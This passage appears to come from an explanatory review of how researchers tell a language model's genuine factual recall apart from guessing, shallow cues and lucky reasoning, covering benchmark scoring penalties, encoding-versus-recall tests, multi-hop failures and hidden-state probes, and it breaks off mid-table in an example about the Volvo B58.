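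Removing the right answer from the options can make elimination harder. Mancoridis and Hitzig had models rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new version. The model has to reject every other option, so choosing the most plausible one no longer works. After correction for chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15. Some failures may have come from the rewriting, since each model wrote its own test.

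Researchers can also estimate guessing by withholding the information a question depends on. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Six frontier models that saw only the question text answered 11.2% of the questions correctly on average. About 3 of those percentage points came from chance on yes-or-no and other two-way questions. The paper attributes the other 8 to facts the models recalled from training on public documents. It bases this split on the type of question, so the 8 points may also include answers that a model inferred from a cue in the wording.

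Questions without answer options are hard to get right by chance, but they can hide partial knowledge. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) makes this point about a counting test that gives credit only for the exact number. A model that can tell the count is around 200 may spread its answers over 20 nearby values, so it would be right about one time in 20 and score almost as badly as a model with no idea of the count.

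### Why "right at least once" is a poor test

A model that gives the right answer with probability p on each try gives it at least once in n tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each try, its chance of giving it at least once rises from 63% in 100 tries to 95% in 300. So if researchers count a fact as known whenever the right answer appears once, almost any model will seem to know almost anything after enough tries, provided the right answer has a nonzero probability.

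Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use a criterion of this kind. They ask each question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with random sampling, and class the fact as "known" if any of the seven answers is right. For one of their examples, the largest planet in the solar system, a model that picked one of the eight planets at random each time would have a 61% chance of naming Jupiter at least once. Fang and Tang separate "highly known" facts from "weakly known" ones, which the model gets right only in some of the random samples, but a fact the model guessed by luck can still count as "weakly known".

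Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) warn about this measure in *Keep Guessing?*. Earlier work had found that Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of difficult maths problems on a single try but 57% at least once in 10,000 tries. Yona and colleagues suspected that many of these successes were guesses rather than evidence of a large hidden ability, because the answers to such problems are often small whole numbers.

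To test whether repeated sampling does better than guessing, one study compared language models with a method that ignores the problem. For every problem, it guesses the most common answers in the dataset's training portion, in order of frequency. On 128 maths problems with up to 1,000 tries each, all the Pythia models did worse than this method. Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better, with the right answer among its 1,000 samples for 97% of problems, against 73% for the guesses. But ten samples from Llama followed by the 990 most common answers reached 91%, so Llama's other 990 samples gained only six points over guessing.

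The list eventually beat the models on a second dataset, which had factual questions about people, places and other entities, because some kinds of question have few possible answers. Yona and colleagues conclude that models either know an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the list, since a model's samples often repeat answers and the list never does. The list is still a better baseline than zero, which "right at least once" implicitly uses.

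They also read ten of Pythia-12B's correct solutions and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, two cyclists set out towards each other from homes 13 miles apart, and the question is how far one of them had ridden when they met. The model wrote 10 = 4x and wrongly concluded that x = 5, but 5 miles is the right answer. Training on such solutions because their final answers are correct would reward the bad algebra too. More sampling doesn't solve this problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that if a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, sometimes passes wrong solutions, drawing more samples can't make it less likely to pass them.

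### Separating recall from cues and guesses

Reliance on a shallow cue is harder to detect than a random guess, because the cue can produce the same answer every time. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish both from recall. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling her birthplace, or it may only be responding to a Swedish-sounding name.

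They sorted completions by asking three questions:

1. Is the model completing a fact at all? If the next word isn't a suitable kind of answer, such as a place for a birthplace, the case is *generic text*.
2. Is the answer stable? An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. If it appears for only one, the case is *guesswork*.
3. Could a cue explain the answer? The cues they checked for were overlapping words, a suggestive personal name, and a prompt that favours one answer whoever it is about, as when "was born in" leads to "London". A confident answer that rests on a cue is a *heuristic*. A correct and confident one with no detected cue, about a subject popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact, is *exact recall*.

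The heuristic cases used invented people, since a model can't have memorised facts about someone who doesn't exist. Wikipedia page views served as an estimate of popularity.

Saynova and colleagues then applied these distinctions to an influential finding about where models retrieve facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues had reported that MLPs in the middle layers play a decisive part at the last token of the subject's name. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that disrupts the representation of the subject and then restores one internal state at a time. They tested 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these facts, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

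When the four kinds of case were traced separately in GPT-2 XL, only exact recall clearly showed the pattern Meng and colleagues had described. The last column of the table gives the results of a second experiment, which stopped the final position from reading the subject's tokens.

| Kind of case | Where restoring a state matters most | Fall in the answer's probability without the subject |
|---|---|---|
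| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% |
| Heuristic | No single position | Little or none |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final position | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the final position | 7% |

They then mixed roughly equal numbers of recall, heuristic and guesswork cases, and the middle-layer pattern reappeared in the average. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the model retrieves facts in the middle layers, although the heuristic and guesswork cases, about two thirds of the total, didn't show this pattern when analyzed separately. So the original finding holds for exact recall, but not for correct answers in general.

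A small classifier could use the tracing results to distinguish the four kinds with 72% to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%. This suggests that a model's internal activity could help show whether it recalled a correct answer or guessed it. But the filters can only show that a cue *might* explain an answer, and they missed some cues. Results also varied with the probability of the answer, so part of the difference between recall and guesswork may be due to confidence. The other two models tested, Llama 2 7B and 13B, gave similar results, but all three are several generations old.

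### One answer in two hidden worlds

Another approach is to design questions that a model can't answer from the information it has. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables describing five candidates and rules for deciding whether exactly one qualified. One entry that mattered was missing. The instructions said that a missing entry was unknown, not false, and allowed the model one request to look it up.

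Each table had two hidden versions, or worlds. In one, the missing entry left the model's likely choice as the only candidate who qualified. In the other, a second candidate also qualified, so the correct reply was that the table established no single answer. The model saw the same text in both worlds and could distinguish them only by looking up the missing entry. If it named a candidate without doing so, its answer was right in one world and wrong in the other.

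A program can detect such answers without information about which world is real. It tries every possible value for the missing entry, and if the correct answer changes, any definite answer is unsupported. In 64 of these cases, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. Those eleven made up about one in five of its 54 correct answers. When the program supplied the missing entry, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which the evidence now supported.

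In a larger experiment, Qwen gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 attempts. It corrected all 33 when shown missing evidence that counted against the answer, but none when given a reply of the same length with no information. Google's Gemma 4 31B looked up the entry all 512 times. The two models used different prompts and tool formats, so the difference in results may not come from the models themselves. Bronder also tested only artificial tables. The design is useful because it ensures that a correct answer given without the evidence is lucky, so researchers don't have to infer luck from the model's confidence or explanation.

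Ordinary questions can also leave out something essential, such as which of two people with the same name the user means. A model that answers anyway is guessing what the question is about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 52% of answers to such questions were wrong. Models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail first in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers and 16% of their right ones, so the wording of an answer is a weak guide to whether the guess was right.

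### Does bad reasoning show that an answer was lucky?

A model's correct answer is not necessarily a guess when its written reasoning is wrong or irrelevant, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), however, classes such answers as "lucky guesses".

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for 15% of 80. The model's output proposes multiplying 80 by 0.2, states "80 × 0.2 = 12", and gives 12 as the answer. Advani points out that the model should have used 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the multiplication is wrong too, and this second error exactly cancels the first. Two unrelated slips could do this by accident, but it is more likely that the model had worked out 15% of 80 correctly by some other route and that the 0.2 was a mistake only in the explanation.

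Advani collected 10,734 written solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had other language models score each step as 1, 0.5 or 0. He counted a solution as flawed if its average was below 0.8. By this measure, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. The figure is hard to interpret because this threshold counts a four-step solution with one wrong step as flawed, even if the answer didn't depend on that step.

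Stronger models do better under closer inspection. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used a combination of physicists and language models to find the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. But in 22 of those 24 the answer didn't depend on it:

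- In eight, the model made the error while exploring an approach or repaired it before the end.
- In seven, the error was in a side remark.
- In seven, it was a slip in calculation or algebra that didn't affect what the question asked for.

In the other two solutions, the model reached the correct answer by luck. One question was, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute to the bridge. The model instead gave an argument that an *amplitude* goes down. The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so "down" was correct. The other question was how many of a set of values lie below 14. The model gave a wrong argument that every value except zero occurs exactly twice, and counted zero and one such pair. The pair is actually two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count of three was correct.

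Locating errors involves judgement. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and Yeadon and colleagues' lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions. Two cases are also too few to estimate how common such luck is.

A wrong answer is still evidence that something went wrong in the solution. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to find defects in nemotron-3-super's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Solutions with correct answers had 0.17 fatal defects on average, compared with 2.31 for those with wrong answers. But the model got 80% of its answers right, so nearly a quarter of the fatal defects were in solutions with correct answers. These correct answers are unlikely to be blind guesses, since an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Some of the defects may not have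 affected the answer, and the panel may have misjudged others.

A model can also choose an action that works without correctly explaining why it works. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model try to speed up computer programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. In one case, the model said its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

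Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck, but he also suggests that the model had learned from its training text which instructions tend to work. If so, its success was not accidental, even if it was wrong about why they work, just as a cook may know that resting dough improves bread and be wrong about the chemistry. How much of the 72% reflects skill also depends on how often a random choice among the 12 instructions would have helped.

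In a second task, adjusting the settings used to train a neural network, the pattern reversed. Explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of the actions helped. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the explanation score at 10 to 15 points, and a wrong explanation can count as correct when a measurement happens to move the right way. The reversal is too large for these problems to explain, so good explanations and successful actions can each occur without the other.

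To find out whether a faulty step produced a correct answer, researchers can change the question or the step. If the model really uses 0.2 for 15%, it should give wrong answers for 15% of 60 and 15% of 200. If it gets these right, it can calculate 15% but explains the calculation badly. Researchers can also edit the written step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

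### Why models guess

Language models can be right by luck because they sometimes guess instead of saying they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such guesses to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the tests developers use to measure progress discourage this.

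Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

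A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets c/(1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

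Suppose two models each know 60 of the answers on a four-choice test of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets ten of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 point | 60 | 60 |
| 3 points | 60 | −20 |

The penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a threshold of 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. Like the guessing correction, it cancels the average gain from blind guesses. A model that can rule out one option still gains on average by answering, so this penalty rewards partial knowledge. With the penalty of 3, a model gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is at least 75%, so it doesn't gain by guessing between two remaining options.

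Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. But this only rewards good judgement about when to answer if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident in "Sydney" will give that answer even when the penalty for a mistake is nine points.

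## Wrong answers about facts the model has stored

A model that has stored the capital of Australia but fails to retrieve it may answer "Sydney". A model that never learned the capital could give the same answer, but it would have to get the fact from further training or from a document, while the first model needs a better way to retrieve it.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built a test for this distinction. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked each model every trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. They counted a model as ignorant if the right answer never appeared and as having the knowledge if it appeared all six times. They set aside questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

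They then repeated the questions the models had always got right, with different text before each one. When that text was an instruction to be factual and precise, the models got 4% to 12% of the questions wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but now named the Arctic fox. When the text was three example questions with wrong answers, the error rate was 11% to 24%.

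A further instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, but at most about 3% of the errors due to ignorance. The difference is partly because Simhi and colleagues picked the first group of questions on the basis that another prompt had produced the right answer, so a new prompt was likely to do so again. The result still shows that repeated sampling can predict which errors a change of prompt might fix.

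### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction with more questions per fact. Their test needs no access to a model's parameters, so it also works on commercial models. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things that a passage mentions one after the other. Suppose a passage about an invented town reads: "Velby is a market town on the river Orrin. The engineer of its stone bridge, which opened in 1887, was Ida Thorsen."

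Each fact has ten questions. Two imitate the conditions under which the model learned the fact. One cuts the passage off just before "Ida Thorsen" and asks the model to continue, and the other gives the same passage but ends with a question about the engineer. Four are ordinary questions without the passage. Two of these are direct ("Who was the engineer of Velby's stone bridge?") and two are reversed ("Which town has a stone bridge by Ida Thorsen?"), with one formal and one casual wording of each. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the ordinary questions.

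The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. The score for a question is

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

which leaves out answers that are too vague to mark. The model passes if g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A fact is *encoded* if the model passes **at least one** of the two passage tasks.
- A fact is *known* if the model passes **all four** ordinary questions.

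The first definition uses "some" because one context that reliably brings out "Ida Thorsen" is enough to suggest that the model has stored the fact, even if the model fails in another context. The second uses "all" because knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction, so a single failure counts against it.

These two rules would produce a gap even if every task were equally hard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time but all of four tasks only 66% of the time. Results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the rules still account for some of the difference between the encoding and knowledge scores.

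Calderon and colleagues test knowledge both with and without "thinking", the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They test encoding only without it, since a model that thinks might work out the engineer's name instead of reproducing it. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Velby passage | Four questions, no thinking | Four questions, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Doesn't give Thorsen | Fails at least one | Fails at least one |
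| Recall failure | Gives Thorsen | Fails at least one | Fails at least one |
| Direct recall | Gives Thorsen | Passes all | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Gives Thorsen | Fails at least one | Passes all |
| Inference without encoding | Doesn't give Thorsen | Fails at least one | Passes all |

In the last profile, the model may have reasoned from other facts, such as that Thorsen worked on most bridges over the Orrin. The passage tasks may also have missed a fact the model had stored. In a sixth combination, the model fails the passage tasks but passes all four questions without thinking. This occurred for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and Calderon and colleagues treat it as noise.

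### What models store and what they can recall

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on 13 models, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Five of them show the range, in percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
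| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts but can't recall 25% to 33% without thinking (26% to 34% in the detailed results). In these and other models trained to think, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models can't recall without it. Most remaining errors involve facts the models have encoded but can't recall, which the paper calls "lost keys", rather than facts they haven't encoded, which it calls "empty shelves".

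The facts come from the opening summaries of Wikipedia pages, which developers are very likely to include in training data. A model that encodes 98% of these facts may encode far fewer of those found only in local newspapers or specialist journals.

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models store more facts and directly recall a larger share of those they store. Encoding failures fall from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while direct recall rises with model size from about 6% of encoded facts to 24%, 37% and then 47%. Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves storage but not necessarily recall. Recall failures do rise from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest, but the smallest model has few stored facts that it could fail to recall.

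### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth to see which stored facts are hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the stored facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points. Researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to models not having stored them, which is still partly true for smaller models.

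Reversed questions are also harder. Berglund and colleagues found earlier that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have stored the link in both directions and fail only to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question includes the missing name in the prompt. If "Velby" is among the options, a model can recall that Thorsen was its engineer and pick it, using only the direction it learned. The result shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but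 not that it has stored a link from Thorsen to Velby.

For the same reason, it may be too strict to count a fact as known only if the model can also answer reversed questions. Both passage tasks ask for the engineer, not the town, so "encoded" means only that the model can reproduce the fact in the order of the text. A model that fails the reversed question may not have stored the fact in that direction. Without this requirement, the problem would be much smaller but would remain. GPT-5 fails to recall about 35% of its encoded facts under the full definition and 17% when only direct questions count.

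Wording mattered much less than direction. Calderon and colleagues compared scores on formal and casual wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. But because these tests compare overall scores, they would also show no difference if a model lost some facts under the formal wording and an equal number of other facts under the casual one.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

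It's easy to see why thinking helps with a maths problem, but less so with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which has no steps to work through. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- *More varied guesses.* Each round of thinking takes a different path, so eight tries produce more different answers and a better chance that one is right.
- *Inference.* The model works out the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
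- *Recall.* Writing about the band's early days brings out a fact that the model had stored all along.

More varied guesses could raise the number of right answers from none in eight to two in eight, but they couldn't make a model right nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues therefore counted the questions each model got right at least once and those it got right consistently. Models trained to think improved on both counts, so varied guessing can't be the main explanation for their improvement. The Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more parameters have no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step. They got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, which is the pattern varied guessing would produce.

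Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts but only 5% to 20% of facts that weren't stored. This gap is some evidence against inference, because if models were working answers out from other facts, it shouldn't matter much whether they had stored the answer itself. But a model that hasn't stored one fact about a subject has probably stored little else about it, so inference would often fail for those facts too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that recall is the simpler explanation for facts that need no reasoning.

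An experiment with meaningless text gives some independent support. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. The filler gives the model nothing to reason from, but it allows more computation before the answer. On the first set, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

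Real thinking helped more than filler, so the content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This short list restored most of the benefit of thinking. But the model's answer was more likely to be wrong when its thinking contained invented facts.

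Models don't automatically think in the way that best helps them recall stored facts, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which tested four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve this recall.

### Does a helpful passage show that the fact was stored?

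If a list of related facts can help a model answer, so can the passage in the encoding test. The passage might help the model find a fact it had stored or infer one it hadn't.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. They rejected passages like "Airlink is based in Johannesburg," followed by a blank for the country, because a reader who knows nothing about the airline can fill in South Africa. They kept a passage that describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names its singer, drummer and keyboardist, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, which would be very hard to infer. There are fewer plausible years or countries than names, so a correct year or country is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact.

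Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to work out most of the answers from the passages. But GPT-5 may be able to infer answers that such a small model can't. A more direct check would be to test a model on similar passages about events that happened after its training ended. It could pass only by inferring or guessing the answers, so its pass rate would show how far to discount the 95% to 98%.

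### Looking for the answer among the probabilities

Other researchers look for stored facts in a model's output probabilities, or in its hidden states, instead of relying on the answers it prints. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, propose a score called KaRR that corrects for chance. For a fact with subject s, relation r and answer o, it is

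KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) )

For the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, P(o | s, r) is the probability of "playwright" after a phrase such as "Shakespeare worked as a". The first ratio compares this with the average probability of "playwright" after other phrases about Shakespeare, such as "Shakespeare married a". The second compares it with the average after occupation phrases about other people, such as "Thomas Edison worked as a". The probabilities combine different names for the same thing, including "dramatist" for playwright and "Swan of Avon" for Shakespeare.

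The second ratio corrects for answers that are common for everyone, which a model could get right by habit. It doesn't correct for cues in a person's name, as in Dong and colleagues' example, the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Suppose the probability of "French" is 80% for that question, but averages 20% after other phrases about Marais and 10% when the question is about other people's native languages. KaRR is then √(4 × 8), or about 5.7, whether the model recalled the fact or guessed from the name.

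KaRR can also credit answers that a model would almost never give. An answer with a 1% probability and two baselines of 0.01% scores 100, while one with a 98% probability and two baselines of 49% scores 2. KaRR had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human assessments of models' knowledge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best alternative that Dong and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.32.

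*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure, Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the k most likely tokens. In the paper's example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. For Llama-3-8B on questions about popular subjects, Hits@k rose from 48% at k = 5 to 90.5% at k = 100, although the model answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly.

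Those figures greatly overstate what the model has stored. A token counts as a hit if it shares just three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Can" would count for Canberra even if the model was about to write "Canada". With 100 candidates, a model can also score by listing every city it associates with Australia. The very small Qwen2-1.5B reached 75.3% at k = 100, although its accuracy was 1.2%. On questions about books, Llama-3-8B scored 68% and the much larger Llama-3-70B only 44%, which would be strange if the measure tracked stored facts.

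A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because it requires a complete answer. Their prompt allowed models to reply "unsure". When they blocked that reply and had the model continue from its next most likely informative token, Llama-3-70B's accuracy on popular subjects rose from 11.2% to 23%. Other models gained between 0.2 and 7.5 percentage points. Blocking "unsure" forces a model to guess, so some of the new correct answers will be luck.

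### When the first step comes too late

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", it has to find John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which a model answered each step correctly on its own but got the combined question wrong. They removed questions that a model could answer without both steps, for example if it also completed "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono".

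They looked for Lennon in the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt to make the model describe it in words. In six models, they found the intermediate answer at the end of the phrase "the performer of *Imagine*" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. They often found it even when the final answer was wrong. The second step took place in later layers, at the end of the prompt.

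This suggests that the model could fail because it finds Lennon too late. Each layer has its own parameters and information moves only upwards, so by then the layers that could have retrieved his spouse have already run. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer (Lennon in this example) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But in two of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

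Biran and colleagues tested the explanation by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue, so that the information could pass through the layers it had missed. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. The copied state comes from the same question, so the intervention adds no outside information. But they counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs, so the figures are an upper estimate of how often the model got the answer wrong because the information arrived too late.

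A small model trained from scratch shows a related problem. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on two-step questions built from some of them. It learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-step training questions. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts separately. The lower layers found the intermediate answer, but the upper layers couldn't use it to look up the second fact. They had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that information passed through the same layers twice, the model could answer these questions too.

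Models may not always work through the steps in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in questions with three or four steps, the final answer could often be read from an earlier layer than the intermediate answers. They attribute failures to weak recall of the later facts in early layers and to attention layers that don't extract the answer strongly enough. They didn't see this reversal in two-step questions, so their results don't contradict Biran and colleagues' account of those questions.

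Recent models still have this difficulty. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model could recall separately. The models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time and four facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the two facts, with invented names so that the models couldn't rely on memory, they combined them every time. So these models can combine two facts, but often fail when they also have to recall them. Smaller models may struggle even with facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the best models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on a simple two-step question about birth years, where chance is 33%, and fell most of the way back to chance when the prompt included unrelated text.

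A model could therefore answer all four of Calderon and colleagues' questions about a fact correctly and still be unable to use it inside a longer question. Writing out the first step keeps the model from completing that step in too late a layer. Once "John Lennon" is part of the text, the next pass through the network starts with that name at the first layer and can use every layer to find his spouse.

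## Knowledge measured inside the model and at its output

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored only if some prompt gets the model to print it. But a model might have enough information to pick out the right answer without ever printing it. Researchers look for such cases by scoring a set of candidate answers in two ways, from the model's output probabilities and from its hidden states, and comparing the results.

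In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at that position reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's outputs.

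When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers to each question, accuracy rose on all three tasks tested. The gain was small on questions the model usually got right but reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. Accuracy on those groups started very low, so it had more room to improve.

Probes trained on one kind of task rarely did better than the logits on other kinds. Orgad and colleagues therefore concluded that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill such as recalling facts.

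### Knowledge as ranking

A good error detector may only be recognising hard questions, so it doesn't show that a model knows the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method S, which could be an output probability or a probe. For a question q,

K(q) = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (all pairs)

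where each pair consists of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer b. For a question about a capital, every b would be the name of another city. The knowledge score K for a fact is the average of K(q) over all phrasings of the question. A stricter score, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise.

This is a stricter test than judging a single statement. A model may correctly reject "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without being able to identify the capital. To reach K = 1, it has to rank "Canberra" and other correct wordings, such as "the city of Canberra", above every incorrect candidate, such as Sydney or Melbourne. A method that only detects hard questions gets K = 0, because it gives all the answers to a question the same score and K counts ties as failures. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5.

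Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method *external* if it uses only the model's output probabilities and *internal* if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal method,

average K (internal) > highest average K (any external method) + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences small enough to be due to chance. One internal method is enough to meet this condition, but it must beat every possible external method, and researchers can test only a few. A better external method could therefore overturn a finding of hidden knowledge.

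### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the scores with a question they asked Gemma-2-9B: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

The table shows their scores by output probability, P(True) and a probe. P(True) is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when given the question and that answer.

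| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
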